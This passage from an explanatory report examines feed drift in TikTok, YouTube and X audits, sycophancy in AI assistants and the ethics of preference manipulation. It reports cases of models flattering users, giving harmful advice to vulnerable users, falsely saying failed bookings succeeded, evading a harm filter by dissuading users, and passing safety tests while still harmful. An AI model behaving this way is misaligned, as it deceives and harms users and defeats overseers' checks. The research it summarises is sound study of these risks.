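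The smallest counts also depend heavily on the language model's labels. In a test on 350 hand-labelled videos, the model identified the topic correctly 95% to 98% of the time, and its errors were false matches. The accounts were shown more than 80,000 different videos in total, and an average group of eight accounts was shown at least 9,400. If the model wrongly matched 1% of those 9,400 to a topic that never appeared, the count for that topic would be 94, about three-quarters of the 126 counted for vaccination.

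Pecher and colleagues also looked at which side of each topic the feed favoured. Politics accounts that took one side were mostly shown videos from that side, and this did not drift. In January 2026 the researchers ran four more accounts that liked left-wing and right-wing videos equally. Among the left- and right-leaning videos in these accounts' feeds, the left-leaning share rose from about 85% to about 90%. The researchers acknowledge that events in the United States at the time might explain some of the imbalance. Earlier audits had found TikTok favouring right-leaning videos around the 2024 election, which suggests that such findings become outdated quickly.

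### Separating YouTube's share from the viewer's

Audits of YouTube have a longer history of contradictory results. Researchers found an ideological bias when test accounts or recruited volunteers followed its recommendations according to fixed rules. Studies of real viewing over many months found that people's consumption of radical videos did not increase on average and closely matched what they consumed elsewhere. Hosseinmardi and colleagues argue that neither kind of study can measure how much the recommender contributes, because a biased recommendation increases bias only if the viewer would otherwise have watched something less biased.

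A 2024 study in *PNAS* drew on the desktop browsing of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. The researchers picked 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each, 93 of them from people who watched a lot of far-right news. For each history, four accounts watched the first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same viewing data on each account. One account then watched the remaining 60 videos in the person's history. Of the other three, one watched the top video in the sidebar, one a random video from the sidebar and one a random video from the homepage.

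Hosseinmardi and colleagues scored each video by the partisanship of its channel and subtracted:

viewer's preference = score of the real path − score of the rule-following path

Under all three rules, accounts that left the choice to YouTube watched less partisan videos than the real person had. The difference was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right content in the person's history. It was largest for homepage recommendations. The accounts showed no meaningful tendency to become more extreme over time.

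A second experiment measured how fast YouTube revises its estimate of a viewer. Accounts watched either 30 or 120 videos from a far-right history and then switched to moderate ones. Far-right recommendations practically disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, however long the earlier history. They lasted longer on the homepage, and longest for the accounts that had watched 120. For someone who has changed their mind, YouTube therefore has at least two speeds of forgetting, and an audit that looked only at the sidebar would miss the slower one. (*Empire Amplifier* records the homepage, sidebar, search results and autoplay separately.)

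These results are good evidence that YouTube did not pull passive viewers toward the far right in this period, but weaker evidence that the viewers' tastes were their own. The real path consists of choices people made while using YouTube, so it includes any influence the recommender had already had on them. Suppose years of recommendations moved someone's taste from 0.2 to 0.5 on the partisanship scale. The real path would score 0.5. If the rule-following path scored 0.3, the subtraction would attribute the 0.2 difference to the viewer's preference, and YouTube would appear to moderate a taste it had created.

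The study also came after YouTube made big changes to its algorithm in 2019, so it can't show whether the earlier system was worse. Pecher and colleagues cite a large study of YouTube's short videos in which recommendations soon moved from the South China Sea dispute and Taiwan's presidential election to entertainment. That resembles what happened to the vaccination accounts on TikTok.

### What X's code shows and leaves out

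Audits of a platform's output can show that a feed changed, but researchers rarely get to read the code that might explain why. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which, an audit of news apps, had inspected source code.

X is an exception because it has published parts of its recommender several times. Bekavac and Mayer audited the version from September 2025, which is about 615,000 lines long. They traced each decision in the finished timeline back to its source and checked that the served pipeline could reach the code involved. They found 13 dead ends, where the code depends on something X didn't publish. The unpublished parts include the ranking model, the switches that turn major components on and off, and the definitions of the labels that X's language model, Grok, attaches to posts, such as "slop". The working values of 30 ranking weights are also missing.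 The released code sets them all to 0, so running it unchanged would give every post the same base score.

If Bekavac and Mayer had not checked what the code could reach, they would have reported another 36 gaps in code that the current feed no longer uses.

X's treatment of paying users shows how a secret rule can be replaced by a model that people can't interpret. In 2023, the code multiplied the scores of posts by authors with a paid checkmark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. By 2025, those multipliers had been removed or no longer ran. The checkmark is now an input to the ranking model, and nobody outside X can see how much it raises or lowers a post's score, if at all. Even the old multipliers didn't show how much reach a checkmark added. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explains that doubling a post's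 score does not double its reach, because reach depends on how users and the algorithm respond to each other.

In January 2026, X published a rewritten system in a separate repository. Engadget reported that this release lacked the trained model, the training data and the weights on different kinds of engagement. In May, X added a small trained model and a program to run it. A developer who tried to build the release found that the part written in the programming language Rust would not compile. That part referred to more than 60 settings in a missing file, according to *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile* (Roberg, 2026).

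The August release was much fuller. X published its working engagement weights and many of the rules that hide or demote posts, and the codebase grew 10 to 15 times larger, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Users who post at least ten times a month can also download a file of any labels on their account or posts. X said it hopes people can use the new material to learn "why they see particular content" (Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*). The labels mostly help authors find out whether X is limiting a post's reach, and don't explain why a reader's feed has filled up with news.

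Sol Messing, a researcher who analysed the 2023 release, argues in *Twitter's Transparency Theater* that understanding the algorithm requires the model's features, parameters and data. The piece, published by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, sets a useful standard for such releases. X has now published some of the parameters. *What's missing*, an unsigned guide to the August code, lists several things as still absent, including the live model's trained weights, the prompts for Grox (X's software for classifying posts) and the way X builds each user's action history. The action history matters most for drift because the system uses it to estimate what a user wants.

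Readers also need to know whether the published code is the code X runs. Musk promised in July that outside reviewers would check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). A single check would soon be out of date, because X changed the weight on "not interested" several times between August and December.

Nobody can interpret the live model's weights, but researchers could still learn a lot by running it on one user's history with and without a week of news clicks and comparing the two rankings. The comparison would come close to explaining why that user's feed changed. X's engineers can run this test, but outsiders can only run it on the small model, which may respond differently.

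Grok's labels would be harder to reproduce. X generates them once per post and stores them, and Bekavac and Mayer warn that running the same model on the same post again may give a different label. Auditors would need the stored labels as well as the prompts.

### Why an audit can't detect a changed mind

Test accounts are good for detecting estimate drift because their tastes can't change. The TikTok accounts treated the last cooking video the same way as the first, so a growing interest in cooking can't explain why their feeds filled with cooking videos. But the supply of videos might have changed. Accounts on both political sides got bursts of political videos at the same times, which looks more like an effect of the news or a platform-wide change than a revised estimate of each account. Researchers can allow for this by running accounts with different histories side by side. If the accounts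 now behave identically and one still gets more far-right videos on its homepage, the likely reason is the system's record of what that account watched before.

Because a test account follows a fixed script, it also can't show induced preference change. After 300 political videos, a person might be bored with politics or newly committed to a cause, and either change would affect what they clicked and what the feed offered next. The longer an audit runs, the less its accounts' feeds are likely to resemble those of real people who started out the same way.

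A donated history comes from someone whose tastes can change. It might show a person moving from cooking to politics over a year, but not whether they would have done so with another feed. Carroll and colleagues can estimate that only by adding a model of how tastes develop. A counterfactual account that copies the person's history can show what another feed would have contained, but not how the person would have reacted to it, because they never watched that feed.

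## Assistants that learn from approval and remember their users

An assistant can adapt to its users in two ways. A company can collect ratings from many conversations and train the next version of the model on them, which changes the weights used for everyone's replies. Or the software can leave the weights unchanged and save notes about one person to add to that person's later conversations, as with the dinner host whom an assistant recorded as vegetarian.

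Both routes can produce drift. Training on ratings can shift the assistant's behaviour for all users, including those who have never rated a reply, while a mistaken note mainly affects the person it describes. The routes can also combine, because a model trained on ratings may learn to treat different kinds of people differently, and saved notes can reveal which kind of person it is talking to.

Most research on this drift concerns sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its users or flatter them more than is warranted.

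### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training in more detail.

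In the final stage of training, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and the training program makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with memory changes and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

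A small example shows how harmless-looking changes can add up. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the total scores are

honest: 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.6 + 0.3w

The flattering reply ranks above the honest one once w exceeds one third. If w starts at zero and three changes each raise it by 0.12, the honest reply still ranks higher after any two of them, but not after all three, so engineers who tested each change separately would find nothing wrong.

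OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it. The automated test results looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model had just been trained to get good ratings. A model that had learned to flatter people would do well on the test for the same reason it had done well in training.

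By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to quickly reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The company then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B results are good, and to give more weight to its testers' impressions. The two accounts can't show whether OpenAI kept these promises. Its explanation of the cause is also an early assessment. OpenAI did not publish a comparison of models trained with and without the new signal, which would show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

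OpenAI also planned to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That should discourage flattery that people soon tire of. But it could also reward replies that make people easier to satisfy, which is the same incentive long-horizon recommenders have.

### Training on simulated approval

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, explored how training on user ratings could go wrong. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model replied to simulated users, another language model rated the replies as those users would, and the researchers retrained the model on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only separate examples of good and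 bad replies, which is what thumbs-up and thumbs-down data provide.

The researchers built four kinds of conversation in which they expected ratings to reward bad behaviour. In one, people talked about a temptation such as drug use and rated encouragement highly. In another, the assistant tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see that it had. The other two covered advice about trying something harmful for the first time and questions about politics.

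Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged drug use and violence, agreed with extreme political views, and told people that failed bookings had succeeded.

In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded bad replies. Williams and colleagues then repeated the drug-use conversations with a mixed population in which as few as 2% of users rewarded them. The background text described these users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. After training, the model encouraged the first group's harmful wishes and gave the second group appropriate advice. The researchers found the same difference in behavior when the text no longer described the vulnerable users as gullible.

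An example shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose most users give a responsible reply an average rating of 0.7 and a harmful one 0.1, while the vulnerable 2% give the responsible reply an average of 0.3 and the harmful one 0.9.

| Policy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Responsible with everyone | 0.98 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.692 |
| Harmful with everyone | 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.116 |
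| Harmful only with the vulnerable 2% | 0.98 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.704 |

The targeted policy earns the highest rating, so training favours it if the model can tell the groups apart. But the average rating rises by less than 2%, and a company that watched only the average would probably conclude that its product had improved slightly.

Standard tests did not reveal the problem either. After training with users of whom 2% were vulnerable, the model scored the same as the original model on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Those tests contain few of the cues that triggered the harmful replies.

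The researchers also tried to prevent the behaviour, first by mixing ordinary safety training into each round. Even when it made up 75% of the data, this training did little to reduce the harmful replies, but it improved the model's scores on the public tests. A company could therefore become more confident in a model that was still harmful.

The researchers then used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking conversations it made the problem harder to see. The model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk people out of their trips, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. In the drug-use and political conversations, the filter caught most of the openly harmful replies, but training on the remaining borderline ones still taught the model to be harmful. No version of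 the filter worked best in every setting.

The model's written reasoning was not a reliable warning sign either. When the researchers asked it to reason before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

These results are two years old and come from models much smaller than those in today's leading assistants. The researchers also created the simulated users who rewarded harm, and they describe one of their four settings as unrealistic. The experiment shows that models can learn to identify vulnerable users during training if such users exist and leave recognisable cues, but it can't show how many real people would reward harmful replies.

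Later work supports a milder version of the premise. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that people rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than replies that disagreed with them. Ordinary users' ratings can therefore push a model toward flattery. The GPT-4o update may be an example in a live product, though OpenAI reported a general shift in behaviour and no sign that the model had singled out vulnerable people.

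### Whether memory makes an assistant more agreeable

OpenAI wrote that it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. Several research groups have since tested whether memory has this effect.

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues had 38 US college students use a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one, making an average of 90 requests each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

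Each model answered with no background, with a student's full conversation history, and with a short memory profile drawn from that history. The last two columns show regression estimates of the change, in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no background | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
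| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, a short profile raised agreement much more than the full record it came from. The researchers presented the profile with an instruction to personalise the reply, and they note that this instruction may have had more influence than anything the profile contained. Some models also became more agreeable when the researchers put unrelated, computer-generated conversations before the question. Those conversations contained nothing about the user, but sycophancy still rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

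The results for political questions followed a different pattern. Students rated how closely two models' explanations of policy matched their own views. The match improved by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, but only when a model had correctly worked out a student's politics from the history. A model can tell people they were right without estimating their views, but it needs an accurate estimate to slant an explanation toward those views.

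The study can't show how commercial memory features behave, because companies don't make them available for this kind of testing. But GPT 5.1's results show that giving a model information about its user doesn't always make it agree more.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested three memory products that developers can add to an assistant: Mem0, MemOS and Zep. They generated short conversations in which a user held a mistaken belief about science or medicine, or a moral rule that would excuse bad behaviour. Each product turned the conversation into notes. A model then received the notes with a related question that had a correct answer. The researchers measured sycophancy as

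(questions where the model switched to the user's wrong answer) / (questions it answered correctly with no background)

For GPT-5.2, the results were as follows.

| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

Bensal and colleagues attribute much of the increase to what the products leave out. In the moral conversations, Mem0 kept an average of 1.3 notes, about 47 tokens (words or parts of words). The notes recorded what the user believed but usually not the assistant's objections. With Mem0, the assistant's criticism had almost no effect on later answers to the moral questions. The sycophancy rate was 43.7% when the assistant had supported the user's mistake and 42.1% when the assistant had criticised it. Zep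 keeps more of what the assistant said, and its rate was 24.8% after support and 15.7% after criticism.

The label on a conversation also affects sycophancy. When the researchers gave models the whole conversation labelled as memories, sycophancy on the moral questions was 21.4%, compared with 12.6% when the same text had a minimal label. Models seem to give more weight to a statement when they receive it as a fact about the user.

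Memory helped when the user had been right. On moral questions that a model had first answered wrongly, correct notes from Mem0 or MemOS led it to the right answer about 87% of the time. Memory also worked well when users openly changed their minds. Mem0's rate dropped from 42.1% to 6.9% if the user accepted the correction in the original conversation. If a user changes their mind later without telling the assistant, the old note stays in place and the assistant's estimate is out of date.

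Bensal and colleagues reduced sycophancy by replacing Mem0's notes with a summary of similar length that covered both sides of the conversation. Sycophancy on the moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, and accuracy on a separate test of long-term recall rose from 73.6% to 75.7%. They don't recommend the summaries as a finished product, because nothing reconciles an old summary with a newer one that contradicts it.

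Other groups have built tests for the same risk. *PersistBench* (2026) separates notes about a user's beliefs, identity and claimed expertise, each of which can prompt a model to agree. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) checks whether an assistant ignores, limits, updates or uses a note as the situation requires. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) covers agents that save users' claims in the agents' own lasting profiles or skills, where one mistaken claim could affect many later tasks without the user repeating it.

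Jain's and Bensal's groups compared replies with and without background at a single point in time. They found that memory can raise agreement, but neither group tested whether agreement keeps growing over months.

### What flattery does to people

In experiments, people mostly fail to recognize and discount flattery. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, 2025), novices worked on a problem with a chatbot that either validated their misconceptions or corrected them. They relied on the validating chatbot in unhelpful ways in 47.4% of interactions, compared with 3% for the correcting one. They rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% did not notice the sycophancy. A company could not have used those ratings to tell which chatbot was misleading its users.

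In their most realistic experiment, Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI system that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. On a seven-point scale, people who were affirmed rated themselves about one point more "in the right" and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They were also 13% more inclined to use the same system again. In a related experiment, telling people that the advice came from an AI did not weaken the effect on their judgement.

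The experiment had no neutral condition, so some of the gap may have come from the disapproving system making people doubt themselves. The researchers had tried neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. The neutral AI offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Participants with an AI discussed personal topics with it every other day for three weeks.

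By the end, people in the sycophantic group were nearly as inclined to seek advice from the AI as from friends and family, a gap 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people. The satisfaction measure was exploratory, so that result needs to be replicated.

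This experiment can separate changes in people from changes in the system better than most studies of feeds can. Over the three weeks, people felt more and more understood by the AI, and the rise was steeper in the sycophantic group than in the neutral one. The AI forgot each conversation as soon as it ended and its instructions stayed the same, so the trend must have come from the people themselves, perhaps because they became more used to confiding in it. Where they wanted to seek advice shifted early and then stayed roughly level, which looks more like a single step than a continuing drift.

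Letting people choose an assistant's personality, as OpenAI proposed after the GPT-4o withdrawal, may not protect them. When Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three kinds of AI without labels, 54.6% chose to keep using the sycophantic one. They tended to choose it because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them best. People who preferred the challenging system more often said it gave the most objective advice.

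### Agents that buy things

A flattering reply still leaves the decision to the user, whereas an agent that shops on someone's behalf can make the decision itself. Gal and Elkin-Koren divide its work into four stages:

1. **Data.** The agent gathers the user's stated wishes, past purchases, searches and emails, along with readings from sensors and information about what is for sale.
2. **Analysis.** It estimates what the user needs and compares the options. A second pet, for example, suggests that the household will need twice as much pet food.
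3. **Decision.** It selects a product by combining the estimate with the available offers.
4. **Execution.** It negotiates, orders, pays and arranges delivery.

The purchase may then become part of the data for the next round. Gal and Elkin-Koren warn that this can make demand self-perpetuating, because the agent predicts future preferences from past behaviour and then adds its own choices to the record of that behaviour.

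Suppose a shopper likes two brands of coffee equally and happens to have bought brand A three times and brand B twice. An agent takes over and each week buys the brand with more purchases on record. After a year the record holds 55 purchases of A and two of B, so A's share has risen from 60% to 96%. The shopper now appears to strongly prefer A, although their taste never changed and the agent made the last 52 choices.

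Users are less likely to correct this feedback loop than the one in a feed. In the news-and-cooking example, the user's click or lack of one could show that the system's prediction was wrong. Here the agent makes the prediction and then makes the purchase that seems to confirm it. The user can still return the coffee or complain, but Gal and Elkin-Koren expect most people to accept an agent's choices without checking them, as they do with online contracts. Users are also unlikely to miss a product if they never learn that the agent rejected it.

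A designer could weaken the loop by recording who made each purchase and learning only from the user's own. The agent could also buy brand B occasionally and ask which the user preferred. Neither step would undo a real change in taste. After a year of drinking brand A, the shopper may have come to prefer it, and the purchase record would look the same whether or not that had happened.

Many of the examples in Gal and Elkin-Koren's 2017 paper are programs with narrow jobs, such as reordering detergent or pet food. OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, in use in late 2026, are personal agents for general use. An agent that holds conversations can ask whether the user is tired of brand A, which a program in a washing machine cannot do. But a general agent could also spread a mistake further. If it saved the note "prefers the cheapest option" after one hotel booking, the note could affect the flights,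 groceries and gifts it bought later. How much its past purchases led it to buy more of the same would depend on whether it treated them as evidence of what the user likes.

The benefits can be large. In the two hours a person might spend comparing a handful of offers, an agent could compare thousands, including some in languages the person can't read. It could also check contract terms that few people read. An agent has no appetite, so chocolate displayed beside the till won't tempt it. Gal and Elkin-Koren add that sellers may find new ways to manipulate agents, including some that a human shopper would avoid.

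An agent could also help people change habits they dislike. Gal and Elkin-Koren describe a shopper who thinks she spends most of her food budget on healthy food but in fact spends a lot on chocolate. An agent could point this out, but it is less obvious what it should buy for her next. If it learned only from her purchases, it would keep ordering chocolate, and more reliably than she did. To correct the habit, it would have to give more weight to her stated wish for vegetables than to her past purchases.

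### Chats as evidence for advertising

Some companies that run assistants also sell advertising, and they already combine data from different products. Jain and colleagues note that the Meta AI app uses people's activity on Facebook and Instagram to tailor its replies, and that Google's Gemini can use a user's search history.

Data can also move the other way, from chats to advertising. Conversations give advertisers unusually rich evidence because people explain to an assistant what they need and why, but this evidence can mislead. Someone who asks for help choosing a pram for a colleague may start to see advertisements for nappies. If they click on one out of curiosity, the advertising system gains a second piece of evidence for the false conclusion that they are having a baby. The user may be able to find and delete the assistant's note about the pram, but that would not necessarily change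 what the advertising system has learned from the click.

An assistant that gives advice and supplies data for advertising could also have an incentive to steer the conversation. A question about sleeping badly might lead to advice about caffeine and bedtimes, or to a discussion of mattresses, which is worth more to advertisers. Training on advertising revenue could favour the mattress discussion even if training on thumbs-up ratings did not. Gal and Elkin-Koren raise the same concern about shopping agents, whose owners may gain from purchases that do little for the user.

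## When a changed preference counts as manipulation, in ethics and in law

Teachers, friends and good critics change what people like, and many people open a music app hoping it will do the same. A change in preference is therefore not wrong merely because a system caused it. Philosophers, computer scientists and lawmakers have proposed several ways to distinguish manipulation from acceptable influence.

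### Four tests for manipulation

Many definitions of manipulation depend on secrecy. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of an interface that warns people about manipulative chatbots, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from that user. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, treat secrecy as one of four ideas that definitions combine in different ways:

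- Incentive: would changing the person increase the reward the system receives in training?
- Intent: does the system behave as if it were planning the change?
- Covertness: is the person unaware of how the system is trying to change them?
- Harm: does the change leave the person worse off?

Three hypothetical cases show how the tests differ. A music service moves a pop listener to jazz over a year, using songs that fall between the two styles. A video feed moves a football fan from match highlights to betting tips and then to gambling videos. Another feed makes a user easier to predict, so that someone who used to watch a bit of everything now watches the same few kinds of video every evening.

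| Test | Jazz | Gambling | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Yes, if jazz fans listen for longer | Yes, if gambling videos hold attention for longer | Likely, since better predictions help raise engagement |
| Intent | Only if the system picks the in-between songs for where they lead | Only if it picks the betting tips for where they lead | Only if it picks videos that make later clicks easier to predict |
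| Covertness | Low if the playlist is called "A way into jazz", otherwise high | Usually high | Very high, since users see videos and not prediction errors |
| Harm | None obvious | Likely, if the viewer starts betting | Hard to identify |

Harm is the only clear difference between the jazz case and the gambling case. The predictability case probably has the most dependable incentive and the least visible harm.

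Researchers can look for an incentive by drawing a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. For the music service, one chain of arrows runs from the recommendation to the listener's taste, then to later listening, and then to the system's reward. A system with such a chain has an incentive to control the listener's taste. A myopic system lacks this particular chain because its reward comes from the listener's immediate response.

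An incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. A system may never learn to act on its incentive, and a language model can pick up manipulative tactics by imitating novels or internet posts even if its objective doesn't reward them. The diagram also depends on how the analyst separates a person's tastes from their beliefs.

Carroll and colleagues describe a legal-style definition of intent, by the researcher Hal Ashton, that doesn't require software to have a mind. Under this definition, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. The music service has other songs to play, records what people listen to, and gains from extra listening. It is harder to say whether it foresees anything, since a model that predicts the next play may contain no forecast of the listener's taste next year.

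In a simulation, researchers could instead check whether the system would choose different songs if its choices didn't affect listeners' taste, as in Kasirzadeh and Evans's test for user tampering.

A definition of manipulation that leaves out intent would be too broad, because one random recommendation that happened to do harm could count. Requiring intent could make the definition too narrow, because a company's product tests can lead it to choose a recommender that changes users' preferences, even though no model planned the change and no employee asked for it.

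Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably a prerequisite for manipulation. They say someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they meaningfully agree to it and coerced if they don't. But this leaves out some people, because the paper elsewhere defines coercion as reducing a person's acceptable options to one. A football fan who knows what the gambling feed is doing, dislikes it and keeps watching has not agreed to it, yet could still close the app. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) may have the better approach, since it treats covertness as a useful but sometimes misleading sign of manipulation.

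Covertness is also hard to measure. A listener may know that software picks the songs but not what it maximises, and it's unclear whether that ignorance makes the influence covert. Asking people whether a system changed them can prompt them to say yes. People can also fail to notice influence, as most of the novices in Bo's chatbot experiment did.

Under one definition of harm that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms a person if they would have been better off overall without it. This requires a baseline. If the football fan's friends would have introduced him to betting anyway, the feed did less harm than his losses suggest. If the baseline is how the person was at the start, any significant change counts as harm, including what a reader learns from a good news feed.

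Bar-Gill, Sunstein and Talgam-Cohen (2023), in *Algorithmic Harm in Consumer Markets*, define harm as exploiting people's lack of information or their behavioural biases. Applying this definition doesn't require deciding whether jazz is better than pop. A gambling feed that succeeds because viewers overestimate their chances of winning exploits a mistake, while a jazz playlist normally doesn't. The definition is less helpful when an algorithm makes people more predictable, because having regular habits is not a mistake.

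Some researchers count all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it does harm. Carroll and colleagues object that this would condemn software for teaching mathematics, because such software must change what students believe to be useful. People can also ask to be influenced, for example by telling a recommender to get them interested in mathematics.

### Whose judgement counts

After someone's preferences change, they may disagree with their earlier self about whether the change did harm. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper on changing reward functions gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food, and the assistant can't obey both instructions.

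In their model, a person's state of mind at step t is θ_t, and each state of mind has its own way of scoring what the system does. The system's objective therefore has to specify whose scores count. The paper compares eight possible objectives, including these four:

- Earlier self: add up the scores that the person would have given at the start.
- Self at each moment: score each step by the person's state of mind at that step.
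- Later self: score everything by the person's state of mind at the end.
- Self without the system: score each step by the state of mind the person would have had if the system had done nothing.

Suppose a service will play someone 100 songs. At first the listener scores a pop song at 5 and a jazz song at 2. After 20 jazz songs their taste changes, and they score pop at 3 and jazz at 8. Without the service, their taste would have stayed the same.

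| Whose scores count | 100 pop songs | 100 jazz songs |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier self | 500 | 200 |
| Self at each moment | 500 | 20 × 2 + 80 × 8 = 680 |
| Later self | 500 | 800 |
| Self without the system | 500 | 200 |

If the pop songs were match highlights and the jazz were gambling videos, every number could stay the same. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematical influence can seem welcome or objectionable depending on the story attached to it. A rule based only on these scores therefore can't permit the jazz and prohibit the gambling videos.

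Using the earlier self's scores protects the football fan but keeps the pop listener away from jazz. It can also preserve bad starting points. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learns his preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. If the chatbot keeps serving those preferences, it may encourage the patterns even though he would have come to question them.

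Scoring outcomes by a person's earlier preferences doesn't always prevent those preferences from changing. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek badly wants to be a poet but would come to hate the life. An assistant serving his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

The later self has more experience, and people often judge a course or a book better after finishing it. But an objective based on the later self lets the system succeed by turning the person into someone who approves. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to the usual training of chatbots on ratings people give after seeing a reply, which may help explain why such training produces flattery. Long-horizon recommenders are closer to the objective that scores each moment as it comes, and they too can score higher by changing the person.

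Judging a change by the preferences a person would have had without the system allows for natural preference change, which Carroll's group approximated with a random feed. But under this standard, no change counts as an improvement unless it would have happened anyway, so the pop listener's discovery of jazz doesn't count if he would never have found it alone. And if the football fan's friends were already drawing him into betting, the standard could favour the gambling videos.

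Another possibility is to ask what people would want if they were well informed and reasoned clearly. The closest of the eight objectives is "privileged reward", in which a designer chooses one set of preferences as the correct one. A football fan who understood the odds might well reject the gambling videos. The jazz case is harder, because people learn what jazz is like by listening to it, which may itself change their taste. Someone has to decide whether the experienced listener is better informed or has only had their taste changed. Even a system that serves the right preferences can move a person away from them, as happened to Derek.

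Carroll and colleagues also propose an objective called ParetoUD, which requires unanimity. A system may influence someone only if the person, in every state of mind they could reach, would rate the result at least as highly as the system doing nothing. Among the options that pass, the system chooses one that can't be replaced by an option the person would rate higher in one state of mind without rating it lower in another.

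Suppose "doing nothing" leaves the listener with 100 pop songs. The later self prefers the jazz by 800 to 300, but the earlier self prefers the pop by 500 to 200 and vetoes the change. If the earlier self had been curious enough about jazz to score it at 6, both would have agreed. A football fan curious about gambling might also have approved, unless one possible future self was in debt and scored gambling videos at −20. The result depends on which futures the designer considers possible.

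Unanimity is often too strict to be practical. In some of the paper's examples, doing nothing is the only option that meets this requirement. Carroll and colleagues see this as a reason to ask whether anyone should build the system at all. They remain cautiously optimistic because people usually help one another acceptably without settling these questions first.

A simpler approach is to ask users which preferences they would like to have. The 2023 paper suggests that Meta could ask people how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month and have its recommender follow their answers. Meta could then ask whether they approved of any change that followed. Approval both before and after the change would be better evidence than either alone, though users could still be wrong about what is good for them. A platform may also have a financial reason to ignore the answers.

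Even sincere approval may not show that a preference is autonomous. *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility* gives the example of an employee who has to work unpaid after clocking out or be fired. The employee really prefers to keep the job, but that choice is not autonomous because the employer has illegitimately narrowed the options. Preferences that result from deceit are not autonomous either. The football fan may now love gambling videos, but that doesn't make the way he came to love them acceptable.

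### Choosing to hand over choices

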